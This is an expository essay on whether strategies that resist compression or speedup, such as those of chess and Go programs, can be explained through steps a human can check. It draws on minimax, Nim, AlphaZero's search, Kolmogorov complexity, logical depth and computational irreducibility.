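# Can an irreducible strategy be broken into steps a human can check?

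## Strategies, checkable steps and what counts as an explanation

In game theory, a strategy, or policy, is a rule that gives a move for every position of a game. The strongest computer programs for chess and Go follow strategies that beat human players, and nobody has yet put one of those strategies into a form that a person could learn and play from. Some of them may be irreducible, meaning either that no shorter rule produces the same moves or that no method finds the moves faster than running the program. Still, a program runs as a series of small operations, and a person can check any one of them. Game theory, the theory of computation and research on neural networks all bear on whether such checks can add up to an explanation of the play. The question has no single answer, because "irreducible" has two meanings here and "explain" has at least four.

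### Positions, game trees and perfect play

Much of the vocabulary goes back to Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon defines a chess position as everything that affects the rest of the game: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. A strategy is any process, good or bad, for choosing a move in any given position. For example, a player could number the legal moves and always play the first on the list.

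A game tree starts from one position and branches for every legal move, then for every reply, until each line of play ends in a win, a draw or a loss. Minimax works through this tree backwards. It marks each final position +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won. A position with White to move takes the highest mark among the positions one move later, and a position with Black to move takes the lowest, since Black will pick what is worst for White. Every chess position therefore has a mark, even if nobody knows it. Perfect play never gives away the best result obtainable from a position, and a player achieves it by always moving to a position with the same mark as the current one.

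When the game tree is too large to search to the end, a program can stop after a few moves and estimate a score for each position it has reached. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that guarantees a score of at least +1.

The complete game tree of chess is far too large to search. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives about a thousand combinations of one White move and one Black reply. Over a 40-move game, that makes 10^120 variations, and a machine that checked a million of them a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A "dictionary" listing the right move for every position would instead need roughly 10^43 entries. Shannon also doubted that anybody would ever find a simple, exact formula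 for evaluating a chess position, because the rules are so arbitrary and complicated. He contrasted chess with Nim, which has such a formula.

### A large game with a one-line strategy

Nim starts with several heaps of objects. Two players take turns, each removes one or more objects from a single heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. Suppose the heaps hold 3, 5 and 7 objects, and write the numbers in binary:

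| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum without carrying | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sum without carrying, which mathematicians call the nim-sum, has a 1 under each column that contains an odd number of ones. Here it is 001. The player to move can win exactly when the nim-sum is not zero, and the winning moves are the ones that bring it to zero. All three heap sizes end in 1 in binary, so taking one object from any heap changes only that last digit and makes the nim-sum zero. These three moves are the only winning ones among the fifteen legal moves.

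The proof is also short. Any move changes at least one digit of exactly one heap, so if every column is even, the move makes some column odd. If some column is odd, the player can choose a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column, change that 1 to 0 and adjust the heap's lower digits to make every column even. This makes the heap smaller, so the move is legal. A player who makes all columns even can therefore do so again on every later turn. The opponent always leaves an odd column, and an empty table has only even columns, so the player takes the last object and wins.

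The size of a game tree is a poor guide to how complicated the best strategy must be. In Nim, heaps of 3, 5 and 7 allow only 192 positions but about 16.7 million different complete games. Seven heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 13 objects allow 645,120 positions (Zhou and Riis, 2022, *Impartial Games*). The winning rule is the same for any set of heaps, and the work of applying it grows only in proportion to the number of heaps and to the logarithm of their sizes.

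We shouldn't expect every game to have a rule as easy to apply as Nim's. Nim is an impartial game, which means that both players always have the same moves available. By the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap, provided the last player able to move wins. The size of that heap is the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is not the heap size of any position reachable in one move. All these games therefore share one rule, which is to move to a position with heap size 0. But Zhou and Riis note that for some of them, such as Node Kayles, a game played on networks of points, deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete. Roughly, this means that nobody expects a method that stays fast as the boards grow. The shared rule is still short, but finding the heap sizes it requires takes a great deal of computation on large boards.

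### How a program of the AlphaZero type chooses a move

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its two parts. A neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, used to pick out moves worth examining, and a single score for the expected result. Monte Carlo tree search then uses both outputs to explore a small part of the game tree.

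The search runs as a series of simulations. Each starts at the position on the board and goes down the tree, and at every point it follows the move *a* with the largest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average score of the earlier simulations that went through the move, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of earlier visits to it, N is the total number of visits to all the moves, and c is a constant. The search therefore favors a move if it has scored well so far, or if the network gave it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network scores it, and that score enters the averages of all the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits.

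One of Zhou and Riis's examples, from the open-source AlphaZero-style program Leela Chess Zero, shows how the network and the search can differ. White has a forced mate in two that begins with a queen sacrifice, but the network gave the sacrifice a probability of 16 percent and a knight move 61 percent. The search switched away from the knight move after 11 positions and had found the mate after 15. An explanation of the network alone would have got this move wrong. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) treats "explainable search" as a field in its own right and proposes changes to the search so that it yields more data for explanations.

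This procedure does not guarantee perfect play. How far the best Go programs fall short of it is unknown, and *The Game Is Not over Yet* lists this as an open question. Even their lead over humans can be measured. Lantz reports in *Go Lives* that ten years after AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, defeated Lee Sedol, the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo beat the Go program KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start. Explaining what such a program does therefore means explaining a different strategy from perfect play.

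A program also need not contain the short rule that its game allows. Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim. With five heaps, the network's predictions of who was winning reached 90 percent accuracy. With seven heaps, accuracy stayed near 50 percent, and the moves the network rated highest were hardly better than random ones. The agents still improved against their own earlier versions, although on seven heaps the improvement stalled after about 420 rounds of training. The networks were small and the searches used only 50 to 100 simulations a move, so larger networks and longer searches might do better. Zhou and Riis, however, trace the failure to a general difficulty that networks have in learning parity, whether a count is odd or even.

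*NIM*, a demonstration page from Queen Mary University of London, points to a way around the difficulty, which is to give the network the previous position as well. Suppose a player has just left a nim-sum of zero and the opponent cuts a heap from 7 to 4. The new nim-sum is 3, the nim-sum of 7 and 4, whatever the other heaps contain. A player who remembers the previous position can therefore work out the new nim-sum from the changed heap alone.

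### What a person can check

People face the same trade-off between remembering and reading. A checker, the person who verifies a piece of reasoning, is limited in how much they can read, how much they can keep in mind while reading, and how much time they can spend. A step is a claim that the checker can confirm within all three limits, relying only on claims they have already confirmed. Adding up one column of the Nim table is a step because it involves reading three digits, remembering one result and working for a second or two. What counts as a step also depends on the checker's skill. A club player can confirm a mate in one in a single step, while a beginner needs several.

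A factorisation is a division of a computation or an argument into linked steps of this kind. Factorisations would be easy to find if only the size of each step mattered. Shannon described a computer program as a sequence of elementary "orders". For example, the order A 372, 451, 133 makes the machine add the contents of boxes 372 and 451 and put the sum in box 133. Anyone who can add can check such an order, and every chess program computes its moves by carrying out a sequence of them.

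A sequence of checkable steps can still be too long for a human to check. AlphaZero searched 80 thousand chess positions a second, far fewer than the 70 million searched by the conventional program Stockfish. In its matches it had a minute per move, enough for 4.8 million positions. A person who spent one second on each, eight hours a day, would need 167 days to check one move, and would still not have checked the arithmetic inside the network. The limits therefore have to hold for the whole sequence as well as for each step, unless some method lets the checker safely skip most of the steps.

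### Four requests

Someone who wants a move explained, as Go commentators did with AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, may be after any of these:

- a trace, the full record of the elementary steps by which the program reached the move;
- correctness, meaning evidence that the move is good, for instance that it forces a win;
- compression, a shorter rule that yields the same play;
- understanding, which enables a person to judge new positions without the program's help.

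A trace has to be faithful to the program. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a similar standard "explanatory faithfulness", the degree to which an explanation fits the model it describes. But a faithful trace can still record a mistake. Zhou and Riis give a position from a game between Stockfish 12 and Leela Chess Zero in which White has a forced mate in five. Leela searched more than a million positions without finding it, though a conventional search would typically have found it almost at once. Given enough time, a person could confirm every operation in Leela's search and still have no evidence that the resulting move was right.

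It is possible to prove that a player has a good strategy without giving any rule for playing it. Shannon imagined chess with one change, that a player may pass. White can then get at least a draw from the starting position. If White has a winning move, White makes it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the same position in mirror image, so Black has no winning move either. The argument takes a minute to check, but White still doesn't know what to play, or even whether to pass.

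Compression without understanding is possible because a rule can be short when it covers few positions. Zhou and Riis use a Nim board with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. The rule "Take both objects from the large heap, then take anything" wins every game from there. A player who knows only this rule won't know what to do when the heap of 2 is beside fifty-seven heaps of 1, where taking both objects loses and taking one wins. Zhou and Riis call a player who wins from the starting position a champion, and a player who finds the best move in every position that can arise an expert.

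A player who knows the full nim-sum rule is an expert at Nim but may still not understand why the rule works. The essay *Procedural vs. Causal Understanding* separates knowing how to carry out a strategy from knowing why it works; most people who take ibuprofen for pain have only the first kind of knowledge. In the version of Nim where whoever takes the last object loses, the old rule works until it would leave only heaps of one. At that point the player must leave an odd number of these heaps, whereas the old rule leaves an even number. A player who has only memorised the rule will probably lose, while one who knows the proof can work out the change.

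In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, the philosopher Stuart distinguishes grasping a correct explanation from grasping how the elements of a whole domain relate to each other. The ability to judge new positions is a cruder criterion than either, but anyone can test it by showing a person positions they have not seen. The reasons in an explanation are much harder to test, because nobody can directly compare them with whatever made the program's strategy work.

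A reader can gain understanding in this sense without being able to trace a system's computation. Chess books teach that rooks belong on open files and that doubled pawns are weak, and these maxims help readers judge new positions. Shannon granted them only "a kind of statistical validity" and thought that probably every one had counterexamples. AlphaZero was given none of them, so learning them teaches a reader about chess but nothing definite about how AlphaZero computes its moves. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that the divide-and-conquer approach in research on opaque AI systems fails to show how a trained system works as a whole. If they are right, a checker could verify every part and still be unable to judge the next position.

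### The question in exact form

A strategy can resist reduction in length without resisting it in time, and vice versa. The rules of chess, together with the instruction to work the game tree backwards, define perfect play completely and fit on a few pages, but nobody knows a feasible way to carry out the instruction. Looking up a move in a table of randomly chosen moves takes an instant, but no text much shorter than the table will reproduce it. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, measures resistance to reduction in length. Computational irreducibility concerns time, and means that no method reaches a result faster than running the process step by step.

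For a strategy that is irreducible in one of these two ways, the question is whether a chain of steps can lead to whichever of the four things was requested: the trace, the proof of correctness, the shorter rule or the ability to judge new positions. Each step must be within the checker's limits on reading, memory and time, and the whole chain must be short enough for the checker to get through.

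## Strategies that have no short description

To measure the length of a strategy, we can write it out as a table. Number the positions of the game in a fixed order and put the chosen move beside each number. If every position offers two moves, one binary digit, or bit, is enough for each entry, and the table becomes a string of zeros and ones. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints this string. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, writes the definition as

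C(x) = min { |y| : U(y) = x }.

Here x is the string, y is a program, |y| is its length in bits, and U is a fixed machine that runs programs. The definition puts no limit on how long a program may run. The choice of machine matters little for long strings because, by the invariance theorem, switching from one general-purpose machine to another changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them.

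### Most tables are incompressible

A table is incompressible if it has no description appreciably shorter than the full list of its entries. Nearly all tables are incompressible, because there are far fewer short programs than tables. There are 2^n tables of n bits. Fewer than 2^(n−c) programs are shorter than n − c bits, and each of them prints at most one table. So fewer than one table in 2^c can be printed by a program more than c bits shorter than the table itself.

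In a game with 1,000 positions and two possible moves in each, a strategy can be written as a table of 1,000 bits, one for each position. There are 2^1000 such strategies but only 2^990 − 1 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one strategy in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than its table. If someone fills in the table by tossing a coin for each position, the chance that no program shorter than 990 bits can reproduce it is above 99.9 percent.

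An incompressible table also has no short rule that is right nine times out of ten. If a rule gave the right entry in 900 of the 1,000 positions, a program could consist of the rule and a list of the 100 exceptions, which takes about 465 bits. Unless the rule took up some 500 bits, the whole program would be well under 990 bits, too short for an incompressible table.

Such a table is still easy to follow. At fifty entries a page, it fills twenty pages, and a player can find any position in about ten comparisons by repeatedly halving the range left to search. A checker can confirm just as quickly that the player made the listed move.

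A table that lists a strategy's moves doesn't explain why they are correct. Suppose a maze has 1,000 junctions, each with a left door and a right door, and one door leads to the next junction while the other ends the game. If the builder chose which door leads onward by tossing a coin, exactly one strategy gets through the maze, and it is almost certainly incompressible. The only reason to go left at junction 412 is that the left door leads onward. A checker can confirm this by trying the door, but it doesn't help at junction 413. A person can have the trace and evidence that each move is correct, but no shorter rule and no way to judge a junction they haven't seen.

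### Perfect play is as short as the rules

In the maze, the thousand coin tosses are part of the rules. A game with short rules is different, because Shen proves that applying a fixed computation to a string raises its complexity by at most a constant, however long the computation takes. If the string is the rules of a finite game and the computation works out perfect play, then the shortest description of perfect play is longer than the shortest description of the rules by at most a constant.

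For chess, the program goes like this:

1. List the legal moves in the position, in alphabetical order.
2. Follow each move to every possible end of the game, and carry the results back by minimax.
3. Play the first move on the list that keeps the best result obtainable.

The program also has to follow the chess rule that calls a draw after a fixed number of moves without a capture or a pawn move. This makes the game tree finite, so the program would eventually reach an answer in every position. It also means that a player who keeps moving from one won position to another must eventually win. The program is a few pages long, while Shannon's dictionary of correct moves would have about 10^43 entries, so perfect chess is highly compressible.

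The alphabetical order in the first step acts as a tie-break. In many positions several moves keep the best result, and any of them counts as perfect play. If we settled these ties by tossing coins instead, the counting argument shows that describing the strategy would almost certainly take at least about one bit for every position with a tie. The strategy would still be perfect, but it would have no short description. All the information that made it incompressible would concern choices that don't affect the result, so the lack of a short description does not by itself mean that a strategy's strength is hard to explain.

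### Self-play networks and unrecorded chance

AlphaZero learned from the rules and its own games, so a description of its strategy could consist of the rules, the code for the network, the search and the training, the number of simulations per move, and the random seed (the number a computer uses to generate its "random" choices). Anyone who ran the code would rebuild the network and get the same moves. For a network that learned from human games, the description would have to include those games too.

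But a seed doesn't record every chance event in a training run. Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. For example, a machine that keeps three digits gets 100 if it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Graphics processors, or GPUs, divide long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and the order of the additions depends on the design of the chip and on small delays in fetching data from memory. The tiny rounding differences that result can grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of a network's starting parameters leads to a vastly different network.

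Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, measured how much test accuracy varies between runs of networks that classify images. The standard deviation was 0.027 across runs with different seeds, and still 0.02 with the seeds held fixed.

Better control of the hardware removes much of this variation. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got identical networks from repeated runs on the same type of GPU, but different networks from different types, even with the same seed and data order. Where runs repeat exactly, a description of the strategy only has to specify once how the chip orders its operations.

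Srivastava and colleagues got two different types of GPU to train identical networks. The first machine computed with extra digits, rounded the output of each layer, and logged the direction of rounding. The second machine copied the logged direction whenever its own result fell on the other side of the rounding boundary, and it needed only 20 to 25 of these corrections per training step. The tests used ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and the language model GPT-2.

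These figures allow a rough estimate of how much unrecorded chance adds to a description. For ResNet-50, the log had about 456 million entries per step, so naming one entry and its direction takes about 30 bits. At 25 corrections a step over roughly 78,000 steps, the full list comes to about 7 megabytes, compared with 92 megabytes for the network's parameters.

Neither network played games, and self-play can introduce further randomness. If many machines play at once, timing may determine which games reach the training process first, and recording the order of a million games takes another 2.3 megabytes. The shortest description of a self-play strategy could therefore be much longer than its training code but still shorter than its list of parameters.

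The chance details of a training run may also have little effect on how well the network performs. Srivastava and colleagues note that networks trained on different GPUs can have similar overall accuracy yet make very different predictions. If self-play networks behave the same way, much of what is incompressible in them resembles the coin-tossed tie-breaks in chess.

### Nobody can certify that a strategy is incompressible

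Producing a short program for a strategy proves that it is compressible, but proving that a strategy is incompressible is impossible beyond a certain size. This follows from a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules of proof. For every formal system that proves only true statements, there is a number N such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than N.

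Suppose a formal system could prove that a particular table has a complexity greater than a million bits. We could then write a program that goes through the system's proofs until it finds one of this kind, and then prints the table. The program has to contain the axioms, the rules of proof, a search loop and the number one million, which takes 20 bits. All this might come to 100,000 bits. But the table it prints is supposed to have no program shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. So the system contains no such proof.

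Shen estimates that N is at most about 100,000 for most natural ways of setting up arithmetic or set theory. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) suggest that the complexity of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, might be only 5,000 bits. If so, almost all 6,000-bit strings would be more complex than that, but ZFC could not prove this for any of them. Adding axioms raises the limit only by roughly the amount of information they contain.

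According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), Raatikainen has objected to reading N as a measure of how powerful a set of axioms is, arguing that N depends heavily on which machine runs the programs. Every choice of machine still leads to some limit, so the objection doesn't help anyone who wants to certify a strategy.

A short description could therefore refute the claim that a Go program's strategy is irreducible in length, but no proof could establish it once the claimed length exceeds N. The counting argument shows that most tables are incompressible, so we would have excellent grounds for calling a table incompressible if we had watched somebody fill it in by tossing coins. But a trained strategy isn't a random draw from all possible tables, so we can infer very little about it from that argument.

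The barrier disappears if programs have a time limit, because a computer could then run every program shorter than the table up to that limit and check whether any of them printed it. But even for 1,000 positions, it would have to run about 2^1000 programs.

### Rao's limits on explanation

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) builds a theory of explanation on Kolmogorov complexity. It treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, which for a game means from positions to moves. An explanation is a second function g, with the same types of input and output, that approximates f and that people can interpret. Because g is a replacement strategy, the theory addresses only one of the four requests, compression. A trace of f or a proof that a move wins would not count as an explanation.

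The next premise concerns what people can interpret. Rao writes K(g) for the length of the shortest program that computes g, and sets a threshold of k bits to represent human cognitive capacity. The interpretability class is the set of all functions within the threshold:

I_k = { g : K(g) ≤ k }.

There are at most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions in this class, by the same count of short programs as before. The explanation error function gives the smallest error that any of them can achieve:

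ε_f(k) = inf { E(f, g) : g in I_k }.

E(f, g) can be the average error over the inputs that occur in practice or the worst error on any input. If the error is 1 when f and g give different moves and 0 when they give the same move, the average error is how often their moves differ.

Rao derives his complexity gap theorem from these premises. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then g and f must give different outputs for at least one input.

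The theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions. If g agreed with f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also be a program for f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g). The conclusion is also weak, since f and g might disagree in only one position. If that position never arises in play, the disagreement does not affect the average error. Rao's further claim that an explanation with zero error needs all K(f) bits therefore holds for the worst error but can fail for the average error. A strategy may have thousands of entries chosen by coin toss for positions that never arise, and an explanation can ignore them all without raising the average error.

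Rao's argument about random functions shows that, for nearly every random table of yes-or-no answers, any explanation up to about 18 percent of the table's length has an average error of at least one quarter. Rao's theorem states the same bound for explanations almost as long as the table, which can't be right. For a table of 1,024 entries, a description can store 768 entries exactly and only the more common answer for the other 256. That answer is wrong at most 128 times, so the error is at most one eighth, and the description is about three quarters as long as the table.

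Rao also compares global explanations with local ones, which only have to approximate f in a neighborhood of one input. A local explanation is never harder to find, because whatever is accurate everywhere is also accurate nearby. Rao claims that local explanations have a large advantage for functions that change gradually. His upper bound for a global explanation grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, while his bound for a local one grows only with the logarithm of the neighborhood's size. The proof of the local bound is sound when the neighborhood is so small that a single constant is accurate enough. He divides larger neighborhoods into cells but doesn't count the bits needed to store a value for each cell. If the neighborhood covered the whole space, local and global explanations would be the same, and the logarithmic bound would fail for most gradually changing functions.

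Chess is not gradual, since moving one pawn by one square can turn a winning move into a blunder. Local explanations can still work. A player who wants to know why a queen sacrifice works only needs the positions that can follow it, and there may be few of them if it forces mate in two. But a local explanation can also cover too few positions. If it covers only the current one, the instruction "sacrifice the queen" has zero error but doesn't explain why the sacrifice works.

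A more serious problem for Rao is that K(g) ignores running time. The minimax program for chess takes up a few pages, so any threshold k that allows that much text places perfect chess in the interpretability class. By this standard we already have a complete, error-free explanation of perfect chess, but no person or computer can use it to choose an opening move. With a threshold of, say, 500 bits, the coin-tossed table of 1,000 positions falls outside the class, although a child could look up every move in it. K(g) therefore misjudges what people can follow in both directions. Rao's conclusion lists complexity measures closer to human cognition as an open problem. One candidate that accounts for time is logical depth, which measures how long a nearly shortest program has to run.

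The same problem affects Rao's conclusion that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible error. He argues that an AI system with unrestricted capabilities can be arbitrarily complex. That may be so, but a highly capable system can also be simple. Perfect play has a short description, and no player can guarantee a better result. A limit on Kolmogorov complexity would therefore not necessarily limit how strong a system could be, and a weak player whose moves came from coin tosses could exceed the limit.

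### Understanding as compression

*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) offers a philosophical version of the link between explanation and length that takes account of what people can do. It proposes that to understand something is to compress information about it in a way the mind can use. On this account, one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from an accurate representation with a shorter description. Understanding therefore depends on both the representation and the mental process for unpacking it.

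Wilkenfeld describes a fellow student who memorised a long logic proof word for word before an exam. If he had forgotten one step, he would have been lost, whereas an experienced logician remembers a few main ideas and works out the rest. A player who has memorised an incompressible table is like the student. If they forget the entry for position 412, they can't work it out from the other 999. The nim-sum rule is like the logician's main ideas, since a player can use this one line of instructions to work out a winning move for any set of heaps.

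The obvious objection is that compression often makes things harder to understand. A zip file is shorter than the document it contains, but a person can't understand the document by reading the zip file. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise this example and answer that explanations are the kind of compression that facilitates understanding, which would be circular as a definition of understanding. Wilkenfeld gives a better answer, that the person must be able to reconstruct the information. A person can't unpack a zip file in their head, so for them it is not a useful compression.

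This condition also applies to the minimax program. A beginner who knows the rules of chess and the minimax procedure has a description of perfect play that is only a few pages long, shorter than any grandmaster's knowledge of the game. But the beginner can carry out the procedure only in very simple positions, and so can generate almost none of the moves. On Wilkenfeld's account the beginner understands little about perfect chess, while on Rao's the same description counts as a perfect explanation.

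The drawback is that understanding no longer depends on a quantity about which theorems have been proved. How much a person can unpack varies with skill and has to be measured by testing people. The counting argument still sets an upper limit, because nobody can regenerate an incompressible table from a much shorter set of ideas. Even this limit applies only to information the person wants. A perfect chess strategy that breaks ties by coin toss is incompressible as a list of moves, but a student of the game would want to know which moves keep the win, and the tie-breaks don't affect that.

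Conversely, a short description does not guarantee understanding. Wilkenfeld considers people who know only which button to press to launch a program that generates extensive predictions, and he argues that they don't understand much. Someone who had AlphaZero's training code, its random seed and a record of every chance event in the training run would be in the same position.

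## Strategies that have no faster route to the answer

The minimax program for chess is short but far too slow to use. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for running time, but Charles Bennett and Leonid Levin each proposed a measure that does.

### Short programs that run for a very long time

Suppose a short program generates a million chess positions, and we want a list of perfect moves for them. Each position has about 30 legal moves, so an entry takes about five bits and the whole list takes about five million bits. One program could contain the list and print it. The minimax program could compute the list and might be only 50,000 bits long, but it would not finish in any realistic time if each decision involved anything like Shannon's 10^120 variations.

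Bennett's logical depth is roughly the time that the shortest program for a string takes to print it. The exact definition allows a tolerance of s bits:

D_s(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − C(p) ≤ s }.

Here p is a program that prints x, |p| is its length, and C(p) is the length of the shortest description of p. The tolerance excludes the program that contains the whole list, because the minimax program can generate it from a description a hundred times shorter.

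*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) explains that a deep string contains regularities that take a great deal of computation to exploit. A row of a million zeros is shallow, and so is a table filled in by coin tosses, since the table's shortest program just prints it.

Perfect chess appears to be deep, because every short program that we know for it is extremely slow, but nobody has proved that it is deep. A list of winning moves in Nim would also look deep to someone who knew only minimax, until they learned the nim-sum rule, which is just as short and takes almost no time to apply. No general procedure can compute the depth of a given string.

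Levin's measure, Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t : U(p) prints x within t steps }.

The logarithm makes sense if we imagine finding the program by blind search. One extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, which adds as much work as doubling the time spent on each one. Levin's measure therefore reflects how hard an answer is to find by trying programs, and it penalises slow programs only lightly. If minimax took 10^120 steps for each of the million positions, the running time would add only about 420 bits to its 50,000, so perfect chess is simple by this measure too.

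If a program may use only a minute per move, minimax is too slow, and nobody knows the length of the shortest program that could play perfectly within that limit. A strong chess program with a list of corrections to its moves would work, but we don't know how many corrections it would need.

These measures work for long lists of moves but not for single moves. A tiny program can immediately print the right opening move in chess, whatever it is, so the move is neither complex nor deep. Zwirn and Delahaye reject depth as a definition of irreducibility because a yes-or-no answer can't be deep, even if it takes a long time to find.

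### What a limited observer can learn from games

A person who studies a strong program's games also has limited time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss a related puzzle about AlphaZero. The rules of chess take up a few hundred bytes and the training procedure is short, yet training produces a network with tens of millions of parameters that plays better than any human. A fixed computation can barely raise Kolmogorov complexity, so by that measure AlphaZero seems to have learned almost nothing. They resolve the puzzle by making the amount of information depend on how much computation the observer can do.

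Suppose an observer wants to record some data X, such as a collection of games, in as few bits as possible. They may use any program P that assigns probabilities to the possible data and runs within T steps. They pay for the length of P and for the bits needed to record whatever P fails to predict. If P* is the program that minimises the total, |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)], then

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)],

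where E is the average over the data that might occur. S_T is the epiplexity, the structure that the observer can extract. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to them. A thousand coin tosses have an entropy of about 1,000 bits and almost no epiplexity.

Short rules can also produce data of this kind. If the builder of the 1,000-junction maze had used a cipher with a secret key instead of a coin, the winning strategy would have a short description, and anyone with the key could quickly work out which door to take at junction 412. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time, which roughly means any observer using a practical method. Someone without the key could watch 999 correct choices and do hardly better than chance on the last one. An observer may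 therefore learn almost nothing from studying a strategy's moves, even when the strategy is short and fast.

Chess games contain learnable structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models with 1 million to 160 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess. Some models were given the moves of each game followed by the final position, while others were given the final position first. Inferring the moves from the final position is much harder than the routine task of working out the position from the moves. With enough computation, the models given the position first extracted more structure, although more of the data also remained unpredictable to them. With little computation, the difference disappeared.

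They then gave models trained in each order 50,000 further examples of two new tasks. The models did equally well on hard chess puzzles. In the other task, sorting positions into nine classes by how far ahead White or Black was, the model that had seen the final position first was clearly more accurate. The harder data seems to have made it store more about the board, some of which helped it judge new positions.

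The observer in these experiments was a neural network with a budget of up to 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. Structure that a network can store in its parameters may still be unreadable to a person. The theory doesn't guarantee much structure either. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Finzi and colleagues prove that some data have epiplexity that grows at least logarithmically with their size.

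### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram asked whether we can predict what a process will do without running it. He studied elementary cellular automata, which consist of a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). At every step, each cell's new color depends only on its current color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

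Some of them have shortcuts. Rule 158, started from a single black cell, gives these rows:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 |
| 2 | 11101 |
| 3 | 1110011 |
| 4 | 111011101 |

Every even-numbered row consists of copies of 1110 followed by a single 1. Row 1,000 is 500 copies of 1110 and a final 1, so we can write it down without computing the million or so cells in the rows before it. Nobody knows a similar pattern for rule 30. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its state after n steps is to run all n steps, and in 1985 he conjectured that most processes are like this.

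Taken literally, this definition is too strict. A program could compute slightly altered versions of all the rows and correct the last one at the end. It would never produce the original rows, but we wouldn't want to call it a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore define irreducibility for any computable function f that turns whole numbers into whole numbers:

1. An enumerating machine computes f(n) by writing down f(1), f(2) and so on in order until it reaches f(n). Let T(n) be the time that the fastest such machine takes, ignoring constant factors.
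2. Another machine approximates an enumerating machine if, on its way to f(n), it writes down notes r₁, r₂ and so on in order, and one fixed program can recover each f(i) from rᵢ. The time for a recovery must become negligible compared with T(n)/n, the average time per value.
3. The function f is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes it approximates an enumerating machine.

From this they prove that no machine can compute an irreducible function faster than the best enumerating machine by more than a constant factor. Take any machine that computes f. By definition it writes usable notes, so we can make it pause at each note and recover the corresponding value. The n pauses add negligible time. The modified machine enumerates f, so it can't be faster than the fastest enumerating machine, and the original can't be significantly faster either.

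This conclusion follows largely from the definition, which requires every method to pass through the intermediate values. The hard part is proving that some function meets this requirement. Zwirn and Delahaye list candidates, including n!, the nth prime number, rule 30 and rule 110, but leave a proof for any explicit example as an open problem.

In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn (2013) tightens the definition by considering only functions that have a fastest program. Some artificially constructed problems have none, because every program that solves them has a much faster alternative. Zwirn also describes work by Reisinger and colleagues, who took a game whose rules allow shortcuts and rewrote it in an equivalent form that appears irreducible. A game can therefore appear irreducible because of how its rules are written.

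An irreducible process is easy to divide into steps. Under Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, every way of computing f(n) passes through something close to f(1), f(2) and so on, and these values form a chain of steps. In an elementary automaton, a person can check any cell by looking at three cells in the row above and finding their pattern in a list of eight, so the only obstacle is the number of cells.

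### A fixed board has only finitely many answers

Computational irreducibility concerns how running time grows with n, so it can't apply to a single answer. As Zwirn and Delahaye point out, the fastest program for any finite result, such as the correct opening move in chess, is one that prints it. Even Shannon's dictionary, with its 10^43 entries, is finite, and anyone who had a sorted copy could find any position in about 143 comparisons. Chess generalised to ever larger boards provably takes exponential time, but we can't conclude anything definite about the standard board from that.

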